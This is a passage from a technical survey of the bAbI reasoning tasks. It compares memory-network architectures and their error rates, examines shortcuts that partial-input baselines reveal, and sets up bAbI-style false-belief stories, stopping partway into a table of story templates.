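If both $w_i$ and $e_j$ are 1, the new number replaces the old one completely. If $w_i$ is 0, the row does not change. The network can find a row by its content, much as MemN2N does, or move forwards and backwards through the rows in the order it wrote them. It also tracks which rows are free. These operations all vary smoothly, as attention does, so training can adjust them from the answers alone.

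Graves and colleagues fed the stories to the network one word at a time, without dividing them into sentences. A single DNC, trained on all twenty tasks with 10,000 questions each, got 3.8 per cent of answers wrong and failed two tasks. The best earlier network trained on all the tasks together, a version of MemN2N, got 7.5 per cent wrong and failed six.

The DNC's developers also tested it on harder path finding than task 19, where routes have at most two steps. They trained it on randomly generated maps with shortest routes of up to five steps, then tested it on part of the London Underground, where it found the shortest four-step routes 55 per cent of the time. Task 19 therefore covers only a small part of path finding, a skill the DNC had only partly learned.

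### The Recurrent Entity Network

*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) introduced EntNet, a network designed to keep an up-to-date record of the people and things in a story. EntNet has a fixed number of memory slots, twenty in the bAbI experiments. Each slot $j$ has a key $w_j$, which stays fixed while the network reads, and content $h_j$, which the network updates. In the simplest case, the key identifies a person or an object and the content records where it is.

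When a sentence with vector $s$ comes in, EntNet computes a gate for every slot:

$$g_j = \sigma(s \cdot h_j + s \cdot w_j)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 4 gives a gate of 0.98, which lets the sentence change the slot, and a sum of −4 gives 0.02, which leaves it almost untouched. The network also computes a proposed change to the slot and adds as much of it as the gate allows:

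$$\tilde{h}_j = \phi(Uh_j + Vw_j + Ws), \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j + g_j \tilde{h}_j$$

All the slots share the learned matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$, so whatever the network learns about carrying applies to the milk as well as the ball. $\phi$ is a simple function applied to each number. Finally, EntNet scales the content back to length 1, so older information fades as new information is added.

Henaff and colleagues explain the gate with a two-sentence story in which Mary picks up the ball and then goes to the garden. The first sentence matches the keys of both the "Mary" slot and the "ball" slot, so both gates should open, and the "ball" slot should record that Mary has the ball. The second sentence does not mention the ball, so it has little in common with the key $w_{\text{ball}}$, but it does match the content $h_{\text{ball}}$, which now includes Mary. This match opens the gate, and the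 ball's location changes to the garden along with Mary's. If Mary puts the ball down, the update has to remove her from the "ball" slot, or the ball's recorded location will keep changing with hers.

To see whether a trained network did anything like this, they tied each key to a particular word and examined the slots at the end of a task 2 story. The slots for the four characters and two objects held the right locations. For instance, the football's slot held the hallway, although the question was about the milk. The slots for rooms held nothing useful, and no question in task 2 is about the contents of a room.

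EntNet therefore came close to storing the world state explicitly, and did so before seeing the question. In the story about Sally and the milk, a memory slot that stored the world state would hold the answer to the reality question but not to the belief question. Nematzadeh and colleagues later tested EntNet and other memory networks on belief questions.

A second experiment tested long chains of updates. Two agents turn and move on a grid of 100 squares, and the network must report where they end up. After 40 steps of text, MemN2N was wrong about 90 per cent of the time and an LSTM 23 per cent, while EntNet made no mistakes. EntNet also generalised to texts longer than those it had trained on. After training on texts of up to 20 steps, it made no mistakes at 40 steps and was wrong 8 per cent of the time at 80.

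### Results with 10,000 training questions

EntNet was the first network to pass all twenty bAbI tasks. The table gives selected error rates from Henaff and colleagues' comparison, in percent, and anything above 5 is a fail. DMN+ is a version of the Dynamic Memory Network, which processes the stored sentences in order and updates a summary along the way.

| Task | NTM | MemN2N | DNC | DMN+ | EntNet |
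|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 31.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 54.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 43.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 16: induction | 53.6 | 51.8 | 55.1 | 45.3 | 0.2 |
| 17: positions | 25.5 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 18: sizes | 2.2 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 19: path finding | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Mean of all twenty | 20.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
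| Failed tasks | 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

MemN2N failed tasks 16, 17 and 18, the DNC failed 16 and 17, and DMN+ failed only 16. EntNet did worse than all three on task 3. Its lead over them came from task 16, which tests induction, where they got about half the questions wrong.

Task 16 is difficult partly because it needs three lookups in a row. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) points out that this is hard for a DNC to do in a single step, and a DNC has to answer as soon as it reaches the question mark.

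EntNet was less exceptional on task 16 than the other models' failures in the table suggest. The MemN2N in the table is a larger version with an extra non-linear function after each hop, which helped greatly with positions and path finding. Smaller versions, trained with the simplified start, got less than 1 per cent wrong on task 16, though they failed tasks 3, 17, 18 and 19. The extended Memory Network, which used marked facts, made no mistakes on task 16.

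EntNet's success also depended on how its memory keys were set. A simplified version that ignored word order within sentences made no errors on task 16, which tests induction, when it learned its own keys, but its error rate was 46.5 per cent when each key was tied to a word. Tying the keys to words gave each entity its own slot, which made the memory easier to inspect but made the model much worse at induction. Perhaps a slot with a learned key can track a species instead of an individual animal, and so store the colour of all the rhinos in one place.

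### How the scores depended on training

Some runs of the same network did far better than others because training starts from random weights. Henaff and colleagues trained EntNet ten times on each task and kept the network that scored best on a separate set of validation questions, so they did not use the test answers to choose it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had also chosen from ten runs. Still, the best of ten runs can be much better than a typical run. If only one run in five solved a task, the chance that at least one of ten would solve it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent.

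The DNC's results varied widely between runs. The best of 20 runs failed two tasks, while the average run failed 11. On path finding, the best run had an error rate of 4 per cent, and the average was 65 per cent. Even on task 1, where the best run made no errors, the average error rate was 9 per cent. In *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018) redesigned the network partly to make its results less dependent on the starting weights.

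The DNC's figures in the table come from one network trained on all twenty tasks together, while EntNet's come from a separate network for each task. Joint training is usually harder because one set of weights has to serve every task. A network trained only on path finding, for example, never has to rule out "milk" as an answer.

When Henaff and colleagues trained EntNet jointly, its best run failed four tasks, and the induction score collapsed:

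| Task | EntNet, trained per task | EntNet, trained jointly | DNC, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: three supporting facts | 4.1 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| 16: induction | 0.2 | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| 17: positions | 0.5 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| 19: path finding | 2.3 | 63.0 | 3.9 |
| Failed tasks, best run | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Failed tasks, average run | not reported | 5 | 11 |

Under joint training, the best DNC beat the best EntNet, but EntNets did better on average. It isn't obvious which comparison should count. Someone who needs one working network can train twenty and keep the best, but the average result is better evidence of whether a design reliably learns the skill.

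Joint training helped when data were scarce. With 1,000 questions per task, it lowered the average error of one MemN2N version from 13.9 to 12.4 per cent, but with 10,000 it raised the error from 6.6 to 7.5 per cent. Presumably the tasks share enough vocabulary and movement for training on one to help with another, and this matters less when each task has plenty of its own examples.

EntNet did much worse with less data. The next table gives the percentages of wrong answers when a separate network was trained on each task with 1,000 questions.

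| Task | MemN2N | EntNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2: two supporting facts | 8.3 | 56.4 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 40.3 | 69.7 |
| 14: time expressions | 1.7 | 62.9 |
| 15: deduction | 0 | 57.8 |
| 16: induction | 1.3 | 53.2 |
| 17: positions | 51.0 | 46.4 |
| 19: path finding | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| Mean of all twenty | 13.9 | 29.6 |
| Failed tasks | 11 | 15 |

In the 1,000-question setting, MemN2N does better than EntNet, even on induction. One likely reason is that MemN2N starts with every sentence in memory and only has to learn which ones to use, while EntNet must also learn what to store and when to change it. Henaff and colleagues acknowledged the drop in performance and called this setting an open problem.

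### One network for all twenty tasks

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, used joint training from the start. Their Relation Network does not search for sentences one after another. It considers every pair of sentences together with the question:

$$\text{answer} = f\left(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\right)$$

Here $o_i$ and $o_j$ are vectors for two sentences and $q$ is a vector for the question. The same small network $g$ processes every pair, and a second network $f$ turns the sum of the results into an answer. For the football story, $g$ could produce a large output for the pair in which John picks up the football and then goes to the garden, and small outputs for the other pairs. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so Santoro and colleagues labelled each sentence with its position in the story.

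A limit of twenty sentences gives up to 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, counting both orders and each sentence paired with itself. Doubling the number of sentences quadruples the number of pairs to process, so the method suits short stories. A pair cannot contain three supporting facts, so when a question requires three, $f$ must combine the information from the sum.

The Relation Network passed 18 tasks. Santoro and colleagues compared it with earlier jointly trained networks: MemN2N with 14, EntNet with 16, the DNC with 18 and a variant, the Sparse DNC, with 19. Nematzadeh and colleagues later abbreviated the Relation Network to RelNet, but *RelNet* (2017) describes a different model, which extends EntNet with a memory for relations between entities.

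The last few failures persisted until 2018. Pavez, Allende and Allende-Cid (2018), in *Working Memory Networks*, used attention to select material from the story, then applied a Relation Network to the few resulting vectors, which avoided comparing every pair of sentences. Their network passed 19 tasks and got 5.3 per cent wrong on task 3, just over the limit. Two such networks combined got 4.6 per cent wrong on task 3 and so passed all 20 tasks.

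The Recurrent Relational Network appears to have been the first single network to pass all twenty tasks under joint training. Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) reported the result in a May 2018 revision of *Recurrent Relational Networks*. The network treats sentences as nodes in a graph, and each node repeatedly sends a vector to all the others and updates itself from what it receives. Its average error was 0.46 per cent, and it passed all twenty tasks in 13 of 15 runs, so the result did not depend on choosing a lucky run.

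*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) followed in July. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, passes text through a fixed series of attention layers. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and can stop earlier for some parts of the text than for others. With joint training on 10,000 questions per task, the best of ten runs passed every task with 0.29 per cent of answers wrong, while a standard Transformer failed 12 tasks. With 1,000 questions per task, the Universal Transformer still failed five. *PonderNet* (2021) later reduced the average error with 10,000 questions per task to 0.15 per cent by using a different method to train a Transformer when to stop.

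Dehghani and colleagues also counted how many times their network repeated the layer. The average was 2.3 for the task with one supporting fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three, as one would expect if the network worked through the facts in turn. Surprisingly, Palm and colleagues found that a single round of exchanging vectors was enough for their own network to pass all the tasks, including the one with three facts. They could not say why, but the part of the network that produces the answer may have done the remaining reasoning, or superficial patterns in the stories may have made it unnecessary.

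## What high bAbI scores required, as analysed from 2015 to 2018

When a trained network gets a bAbI question wrong, the answer alone does not show whether the network misread the sentences or reasoned badly about them. In *Reasoning in Vector Space*, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) separated reading from reasoning. They used a ready-made parser to turn each sentence into a simple fact, then worked out the answers with hand-written rules. The system got almost every question right, and eighteen of the twenty tasks needed only one relation between things.

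### The "belongs to" relation

Lee and colleagues translate "Mary got the football" as "the football belongs to Mary", and "Mary travelled to the garden" as "Mary belongs to the garden". The relation is transitive, so if the football belongs to Mary and Mary belongs to the garden, the football belongs to the garden. A reader who wants to find the football can treat picking something up and walking somewhere alike, even though they are different events.

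Lee and colleagues did this reasoning with vectors, using a method called Tensor Product Representation that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed in 1990. Every person, object and place gets a vector of length 1, such as $f$ for the football, $m$ for Mary and $g$ for the garden. Multiplying each number in $f$ by each number in $m$ gives a square table of numbers, written $fm^T$, which stores the fact that the football belongs to Mary. The table $mg^T$ stores the fact that Mary belongs to the garden. Multiplying the two tables as matrices gives

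$$(fm^T)(mg^T) = f(m^Tm)g^T = fg^T$$

The middle term, $m^Tm$, is the inner product of Mary's vector with itself. It equals 1 because the vector has length 1, so it drops out and leaves the table for "the football belongs to the garden".

For example, let the vectors for the football, Mary and the garden be $f = (1, 0, 0)$, $m = (0, 1, 0)$ and $g = (0, 0, 1)$. Then $fm^T$ has a single 1 in row 1, column 2, and $mg^T$ has a single 1 in row 2, column 3. Their product has a single 1 in row 1, column 3, so it equals $fg^T$. If John had gone to the garden instead of Mary, the middle term would have been $m^Tj$, which is 0 when the vectors for Mary and John are at right angles. The product would then be zero, and nothing would follow about the football.

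To find the football, the system multiplies every stored table by $f^T$, which nearly cancels the facts about other things, and takes the latest fact that remains. If a person has the football, the system looks up that person's location in the same way. In one story from task 2, Mary carries the football to the garden, drops it and goes back to the kitchen. When she drops it, the system works out where she is and stores $fg^T$, so her return to the kitchen does not change the football's stored location.

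Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, wrote the same reasoning as two rules of logic. They used $@(x, y, t)$ to mean that $x$ is at $y$ at time $t$, where $y$ can be a person or a place:

$$@(x, y, t) \text{ and } @(y, z, t) \Rightarrow @(x, z, t)$$

$$@(x, y, t) \Rightarrow @(x, y, t+1)$$

The transitivity rule places a carried object where its carrier is, and the persistence rule keeps things where they are. In one example, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. Persistence keeps the apple with John as he walks, and transitivity places it in the office and then in the kitchen. When he drops it, the system cancels the fact that the apple is with John, but persistence keeps the apple in the kitchen. The apple was therefore in the office before the kitchen.

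Persistence is the "principle of inertia" that formal accounts of the Sally-Anne test also needed, but here it applies only to where things are. Answering a question about Sally's belief would also require a rule that people go on believing what they last saw, which none of the twenty tasks requires.

### How the other tasks fit

Lee and colleagues sorted the rest of the tasks by what they had to add to this scheme.

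| Tasks | What "belongs to" stands for | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A person is in a place, or an object is with a person | Nothing |
| 3, 5 | The same | The previous place or the previous owner |
| 6 to 9 | The same | Answers in the form of yes or no, a number or a list |
| 10 to 13 | A person is in a place | Pairs of people or places, and names in place of pronouns |
| 14 | A person is in a place | The time of day |
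| 4 | One place lies beside another | The fact that north and south are opposites, as are east and west |
| 15, 18 | An animal fears another, or an object fits inside another | Nothing |
| 16, 20 | An individual has a species, colour, condition or destination | A general rule drawn from one individual |

The last row uses the same multiplication. One table links lions to Lily, another links Lily to green, and their product links lions to green. In task 20, Sumit is bored and goes to the garden, so the product links boredom to the garden.

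Calling this a single relation slightly oversimplifies it, given everything in the right-hand column. The single relation also works partly because the stories are so restricted. For example, a pronoun always refers to people named in the previous sentence, and no story in task 4 combines north or south with east or west.

Positions (task 17) and path finding (task 19) do require combining directions, and for these Lee and colleagues gave each direction its own matrix. In path finding, the matrix for north undoes the matrix for south. If the office is south of the bedroom, the office's vector is the bedroom's vector multiplied by the matrix for south. To find a route from the garden to the bedroom, the system tries all sixteen pairs of directions and keeps the pair that turns the garden's vector into the bedroom's.

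Positions need different matrices from routes. Going north twice is a route of two steps, but an object below another that is below a square is still "below" the square, so applying the matrix for "below" twice must have the same effect as applying it once. A matrix with that property has no inverse unless it is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore had to store "above" and "below" separately and check both.

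### What the near-perfect scores measured

On the test questions, the system scored 99.8 per cent for task 5, 99.5 per cent for task 16 and 100 per cent for the other eighteen tasks. The best scores Lee and colleagues could find for systems trained on 1,000 questions per task were 72 per cent on positions and 36 per cent on path finding.

These results show a lot about the tasks but nothing about learning. The system used the training stories only to identify the people, objects, places and actions in them and the form of the answers. It did not use the correct answers, so Lee and colleagues could report its scores on the training questions as a second test. The researchers supplied the knowledge that a dropped football stays where it is. Parsing was easy because the vocabulary is tiny and the sentences are unambiguous. A standard parser with basic name recognition made no mistakes.

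A handful of rules is enough to solve the tasks, so a network that passes them may not have learned anything more general. Weston and colleagues wanted the tasks to be as independent as possible, but if eighteen of them share one relation, passing all eighteen is weaker evidence of a wide range of skills than passing eighteen independent tasks would be. Lee and colleagues warned that it "could be dangerous" to judge networks by their bAbI scores alone.

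The eighteen tasks share a structure but are not equally easy to learn. Several of the memory networks made no errors on task 1 but got about half the questions wrong on task 16 (induction), even though both tasks fit the "belongs to" scheme. Lee and colleagues thought networks struggled with positions and path finding because these tasks need several relations. The errors on task 16 count against this explanation, and with 10,000 training questions the same networks passed path finding while failing induction.

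The amount of training data clearly affected scores. Lee and colleagues cite the Neural Reasoner, a 2015 network that repeatedly revises its representation of the question. It scored 98 per cent on positional reasoning and 87 per cent on path finding when trained on 10,000 questions per task, but only 66 and 17 per cent when trained on 1,000.

In 2016, Mitra and Baral built a system that learned part of what Lee and colleagues had supplied by hand. It parsed the sentences, translated them into a logic of events and learned rules from examples. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) reports that it answered 99.68 per cent of the questions correctly. But its users still had to specify what form the rules could take and provide background knowledge for each task. *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018) went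 further, describing a network that learns tensor products from the raw text, with no hand-written encoding.

### Wrong and ambiguous answers in the data

The tasks are not entirely free of errors, though Weston and colleagues had described them that way. Lee and colleagues traced their method's few mistakes to the dataset itself.

In task 5, which is about giving, people sometimes make two gifts to the same person. The expected answer is normally the most recent gift, but Lee and colleagues found two test questions where it is an older one, and two such answers in a training story. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) prints an example, probably one of those two test questions. Bill passes the football to Mary and soon afterwards gives her the apple. The question is what Bill gave to Mary, and the only accepted answer is "football".

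The problem in task 16 is ambiguous evidence. In one story, Bernhard, Julius, Lily and Brian are all lions. Bernhard and Lily are green, and Julius, whose colour comes later, is yellow. The question is what colour Brian is. Going by the majority gives green, the expected answer, but going by the latest evidence gives yellow, and nothing in the story shows which method is right.

Such ambiguous cases are rare. The system's scores imply that it lost two answers in a thousand on task 5 and five in a thousand on task 16, too few to keep a system from reaching the 95 per cent pass mark. Ambiguity also can't explain why trained networks got half of task 16 wrong, since Lee and colleagues' simple rules got 99.5 per cent of it right.

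### Removing the question or the story

A more serious possibility is that a network can answer correctly from only part of the input. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested for this by measuring how well a network performed on altered versions of bAbI and four other datasets. The passage-only version kept each story and its correct answer but replaced the question with a random one. The question-only version kept the question and answer but randomised the story.

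For bAbI, Kaushik and Lipton used a Key-Value Memory Network, a relative of MemN2N that can store two texts for each memory, one for finding it and one for answering from it. Here both texts were the same sentence. The network made three lookups and used vectors of 128 numbers. Kaushik and Lipton write that the sentence vectors ignored word order, but the network's perfect score on task 4, where word order matters, is hard to explain unless the network kept some of that order.

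The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Question and story | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 4: relations between two things | 100 | 22 | 59 |
| 5: relations between three things | 99 | 34 | 31 |
| 6: yes/no questions | 100 | 50 | 48 |
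| 7: counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 8: lists | 97 | 34 | 79 |
| 9: negation | 99 | 64 | 63 |
| 10: indefinite knowledge | 98 | 44 | 47 |
| 11: simple pronouns | 94 | 17 | 71 |
| 12: conjunction | 100 | 15 | 74 |
| 13: plural pronouns | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 14: time expressions | 96 | 18 | 50 |
| 15: deduction | 100 | 34 | 64 |
| 16: induction | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 17: positions | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 18: sizes | 93 | 91 | 53 |
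| 19: path finding | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| 20: motivation | 100 | 70 | 100 |

On the tasks that ask where someone or something is, networks given only the question scored 15 to 18 per cent, about what guessing among six places would give. Networks given only the story did much better. By the first question of a task 1 story, the network has read only two sentences, perhaps that Mary went to the bathroom and John went to the hallway. The answer must be one of those two places, so a guess is right about half the time.

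In task 13, the latest sentence often contains the answer. Lee and colleagues give an example in which Mary and Daniel go to the bathroom, then "they" go to the hallway, and the question is where Daniel is. Sandra and John then go to the kitchen and on to the hallway, and the next question is where John is. A model can answer both questions correctly by naming the place in the latest sentence, without working out who "they" are.

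The same pattern may explain some of the LSTM's scores in Weston and colleagues' original experiments. The LSTM scored 72, 74 and 94 per cent on tasks 11, 12 and 13, and the passage-only network scored 71, 74 and 94. The LSTM could therefore have come close to passing task 13 without using the question.

The 86 per cent on task 2 shows that the question is often unnecessary, but not how much the network reasoned about the story. In the story about Mary and the football, all three questions ask where the football is, because nobody has touched any other object. A network that cannot see the question can therefore assume that it is about the football. The network may still have to follow the football from Mary to the garden, but it could also just name the latest place mentioned, which is right for two of the three questions.

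In task 20, the latest sentence almost completely determines the next question. After "Sumit is bored", the question is where Sumit will go. After he goes to the garden, the question is why he went there, and after he picks up the football, the question is why he picked it up. The passage-only network answered every question in this task correctly.

The fixed pairings of motives, places and objects also explain most of the network's 70 per cent score from the question alone. "Why did Sumit get the football?" has only one possible answer, "bored". "Why did Yann go to the kitchen?" has two, "hungry" and "thirsty". For "Where will Yann go?", the best guess is "kitchen", which is right for two of the four conditions. If all conditions and kinds of question were equally common, answering this way would be right 75 per cent of the time.

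Task 18 is the only task where the question alone nearly gave the answer, probably because of how the generator sets the size of chocolate. In a copy of the public generator, a settings file called *world sizes* fixes that size at 0.5 but leaves the sizes of the suitcase, the box and other containers open. If the generator always makes those containers larger, the chocolate fits in the suitcase in every story and the suitcase never fits in the chocolate. Four of the five questions in the task 18 story that Lee and colleagues print mention the chocolate. A network that answered four-fifths of the questions correctly without using the story and guessed the rest would score 90 per cent.

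### How far these results reach

Kaushik and Lipton report that the passage-only network did at least as well as the full network on tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20. On tasks 3 and 16, this is mainly because their full network did badly. It scored 39 per cent on task 3, against 60 for the passage-only network. The full network could have reached 60 by ignoring the question, so its training must have gone wrong. MemN2N had already scored 98 per cent on task 3, and EntNet had almost perfect scores on task 16. The evidence of a shortcut is much stronger for tasks 13 and 20, where the full network did well.

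*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) cites the 91 per cent on task 18 as a sign that models exploit shortcuts instead of solving the task as expected. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that a model could get 91 per cent by using shortcuts. A network that also sees the story might use the story for every question, and one that gets more than 99 per cent right, as EntNet did, must use it for at least some.

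SQuAD, a large collection of questions that paid workers wrote about text passages, did not have this weakness. Kaushik and Lipton's network got 70.7 per cent of its answers exactly right from the passage and question together, 10.9 per cent from the passage alone and 0.6 per cent from the question alone. Part of the contrast arises because a SQuAD answer can be any stretch of the passage, while a bAbI answer usually comes from a handful of words, so even an uninformed guess is often right.

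### The tasks as unit tests

Weston and colleagues had anticipated the objection that someone could hand-code solutions to the tasks. They wrote that doing so would miss the purpose, which was to find models that can learn to detect and combine patterns in sequences of symbols. They also suggested reducing the stories to bare symbols, and the public generator has a setting for this. Its documentation, *bAbI tasks*, also describes settings for longer routes and for questions that take more size comparisons.

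This is a good answer to Lee and colleagues' analysis. A programmer can write XOR in one line, but the problem was informative because a class of networks could not represent it. Likewise, a few rules may be enough to solve the bAbI tasks, but it is still useful to know whether a network can discover those rules from questions and answers. But Weston and colleagues underestimated how easy it would be to write a solution by hand. They took the failures of their SVM, which used hand-built features, as a sign that writing one was "not straightforward".

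The reply is less convincing against Kaushik and Lipton's results. A software test is useful only if it fails when the function is broken, but their network scored 100 per cent on task 20 even though it could not connect the question to the story.

Of the forty question-only and passage-only scores, only the 100 on task 20 reaches the pass mark of 95 per cent, although a stronger network might have raised a few others to that level. Average scores are easier to misread than passes. The passage-only scores average 62 per cent over the twenty tasks, while the LSTM averaged 49 per cent in 2015 with both the question and the story, though the two networks may have had different amounts of training data.

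Kaushik and Lipton recommended that researchers report question-only and passage-only scores with every new dataset and every new model. Without these scores, readers cannot tell whether a network scores higher because it matches the question to the story better, as its designers usually claim, or only because it guesses better from the story alone. They suspected that researchers had little incentive to report them, because such results make a dataset look less impressive.

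*JustLogic* (2025), a computer-generated test of deduction, does include them. A model reads a paragraph and labels a statement true, false or uncertain, so guessing scores 33 per cent. A simple classifier given only the statement scored 63 per cent. A similar classifier given the paragraph as well scored only 38 per cent, so a poor score on the full input does not rule out a shortcut. A rule that checked whether the statement's content occurred in the paragraph, then looked for a few wordings of negation, scored 72 per cent.

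That last rule compares the statement with the paragraph, so a test that removes either one would not have fully exposed it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) argues more generally that a low score on part of the input does not prove that a dataset has no shortcut, although a high score proves that it has one. Feng and colleagues built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no model could detect from one part of the input alone.

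False-belief stories can contain this kind of pattern. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, a network could answer by naming the object's first location unless the question asks where the object is now. It would need the story to find the first location and the question to know whether to name it, so neither a question-only nor a passage-only test would detect this rule.

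## The first false-belief stories in bAbI form, 2017

The twenty bAbI tasks contain no questions about what a character believes. Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017), in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, wrote bAbI-style stories with such questions and used them to test MemN2N, the memory network that had passed most of the original tasks. MemN2N failed, even after training on stories just like those in the test. It did much better once Grant and colleagues gave it a separate memory for each character, but they also gave it a list of the sentences each character had witnessed.

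### Why a belief question needs more than the world state

To answer "Where is the milk?", a reader needs only one part of the world state, a record $W$ of the milk's location. Whenever a sentence moves the milk to a new place $x$, the reader updates the record:

$$W \leftarrow x$$

It makes no difference who moved the milk or who was watching.

To answer "Where will Sally look for the milk?", the reader also needs a record of where Sally believes the milk is. Each character $a$ needs a record of this kind, $B_a$, which changes only when that character observes the event:

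$$B_a \leftarrow x \quad \text{if } a \text{ observes the event}$$

A second-order question, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look, needs a record for a pair of characters. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) writes such a record with two subscripts, so $B_{\text{Anne, Sally}}$ is Anne's estimate of Sally's belief. It should change only if Anne observes the event and thinks that Sally does too:

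$$B_{a,b} \leftarrow x \quad \text{if } a \text{ observes the event and believes that } b \text{ observes it}$$

The order of the pair matters, because Anne can be wrong about Sally's belief while Sally is right about Anne's. For $n$ characters, tracking the milk requires one record in the world state, $n$ first-order records and $n(n-1)$ second-order records, for a total of $n^2 + 1$. That makes five records for Sally and Anne, and 17 for the four characters of a typical bAbI story.

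If a character misses an event, the character's record keeps its old value, in line with the "principle of inertia" in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013).

The table applies these rules to one of Grant and colleagues' stories, which begins with Sally and Anne together in the kitchen.

| Sentence | Who observes it | $W$ | $B_{\text{Sally}}$ | $B_{\text{Anne}}$ | $B_{\text{Sally, Anne}}$ | $B_{\text{Anne, Sally}}$ |
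|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally placed the milk in the pantry. | both | pantry | pantry | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Sally exited the kitchen. | both | pantry | pantry | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Anne moved the milk to the fridge. | Anne | fridge | pantry | fridge | pantry | pantry |
| Sally entered the kitchen. | both | fridge | pantry | fridge | pantry | pantry |

After the third sentence, the milk is in the fridge, but Sally still believes it is in the pantry. Sally also assumes that Anne believes this, and Anne knows that Sally does not know about the move. A reader with only one record of the milk's location could correctly answer "Where is the milk?" or "Where will Sally look?", but not both. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) use much the same rules to guide language models. They call the typical mistake "perspective leakage", in which a model answers from the true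 state of the world when asked about someone's belief.

Nothing changes in the last row because Grant and colleagues assume that Sally cannot see into the fridge when she comes back. In their 2018 dataset, Nematzadeh and colleagues assumed instead that anyone who enters a room learns where its objects are, so Sally's belief would change to "fridge" as she walked in. The stories do not state either assumption, so a network has to learn it from the answers.

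A network does not have to maintain all these records as it reads. In these stories, Sally believes the milk is where she last observed it, so a network that stores every sentence, as MemN2N does, could work out her belief afterwards. It would have to find the sentence in which Sally leaves, then the latest earlier sentence about the milk. Task 3 also asks where an object was earlier, but its question names the place that marks the cut-off ("before the office"). For the Sally question, the network has to work out from the story whether there is a cut-off.

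### Working out who observes an event

The rules give the right answers only if the reader correctly identifies who observes each event. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* (2014) showed how easily a formal account can go wrong here. He wrote the Sally-Anne story in dynamic epistemic logic, which represents what each character considers possible and updates it after every action. In his first version, the definition of Anne's action specified that Anne knew she was moving the marble while Sally thought nothing had happened.

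This version gave the right answer for the usual story. Bolander then removed the step in which Sally leaves the room. Sally was now present when Anne moved the marble, but the logic still implied that she believed it was in the basket, because the definition of the action already specified that she would miss the move.

Bolander corrected this by adding a record of who can currently see whom. An action then changes the beliefs of the person who performs it and of anyone who can see that person, while everyone else still believes that nothing happened. Leaving a room or looking through a window changes the record.

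The new version also handled a second-order story. John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves, then watches through the window, unnoticed, as Mary moves it to a box. John now believes the chocolate is in the box, but Mary thinks he believes it is in the drawer. The pairs need their own records because his belief differs from what she thinks he believes. The new version still could not handle the ice-cream van story, because it could not represent an untrue announcement or the correction of a false belief.

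### Why task 20 does not test beliefs

Task 20, on people's motives, might seem to require more than a world state, because the properties stored in Weston and colleagues' simulation include "the mental state of actors (e.g. hungry)".

One story in task 20 comes close to containing a false belief. It appears in RawthiL's *Fix*, an update that added the task to a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. Yann is hungry and Jason is thirsty. Jason goes to the kitchen. Sumit, who is also hungry, follows him and takes the apple. Jason picks up the milk. Then Yann goes to the kitchen. The question is why Yann went there, and the answer is "hungry".

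If Yann expected to find the apple in the kitchen, he was mistaken, because Sumit already had it. But no question depends on what Yann expected. A model needs only Yann's condition to answer this question, and the story's first sentence states it.

Hunger is also a different kind of mental state from belief. A belief about where the apple is can be true or false, but hunger isn't about where anything is, so it cannot conflict with the facts. The simulation can store "Yann is hungry" in the same world state as "the milk is in the kitchen", without a separate record for each reader or character. A model may not even have to use that record properly, since Kaushik and Lipton's network answered all of task 20 correctly without access to the questions.

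To test belief, task 20 would have to make people's destinations depend on where they think the food is. Suppose Yann sees the apple in the garden and leaves, and Sumit then carries it to the office. If Yann becomes hungry, he should go to the garden. The apple must not start in the kitchen, because a model that had memorised that hungry people go to the kitchen would then answer correctly without tracking Yann's belief.

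### The three story templates

Grant and colleagues generated their stories in much the same way as the bAbI tasks. They defined a small world of people, objects and containers, and listed what the people could do or believe. A template fixed the order of these actions and beliefs, such as someone dropping an object, picking it up and leaving, and a program filled in the names. They used three templates, each with a true-belief and a false-belief version. In the examples below, the answer is always "fridge" in the true-belief version and "pantry" in the false-belief one.

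| Template | True-belief version | False-belief version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
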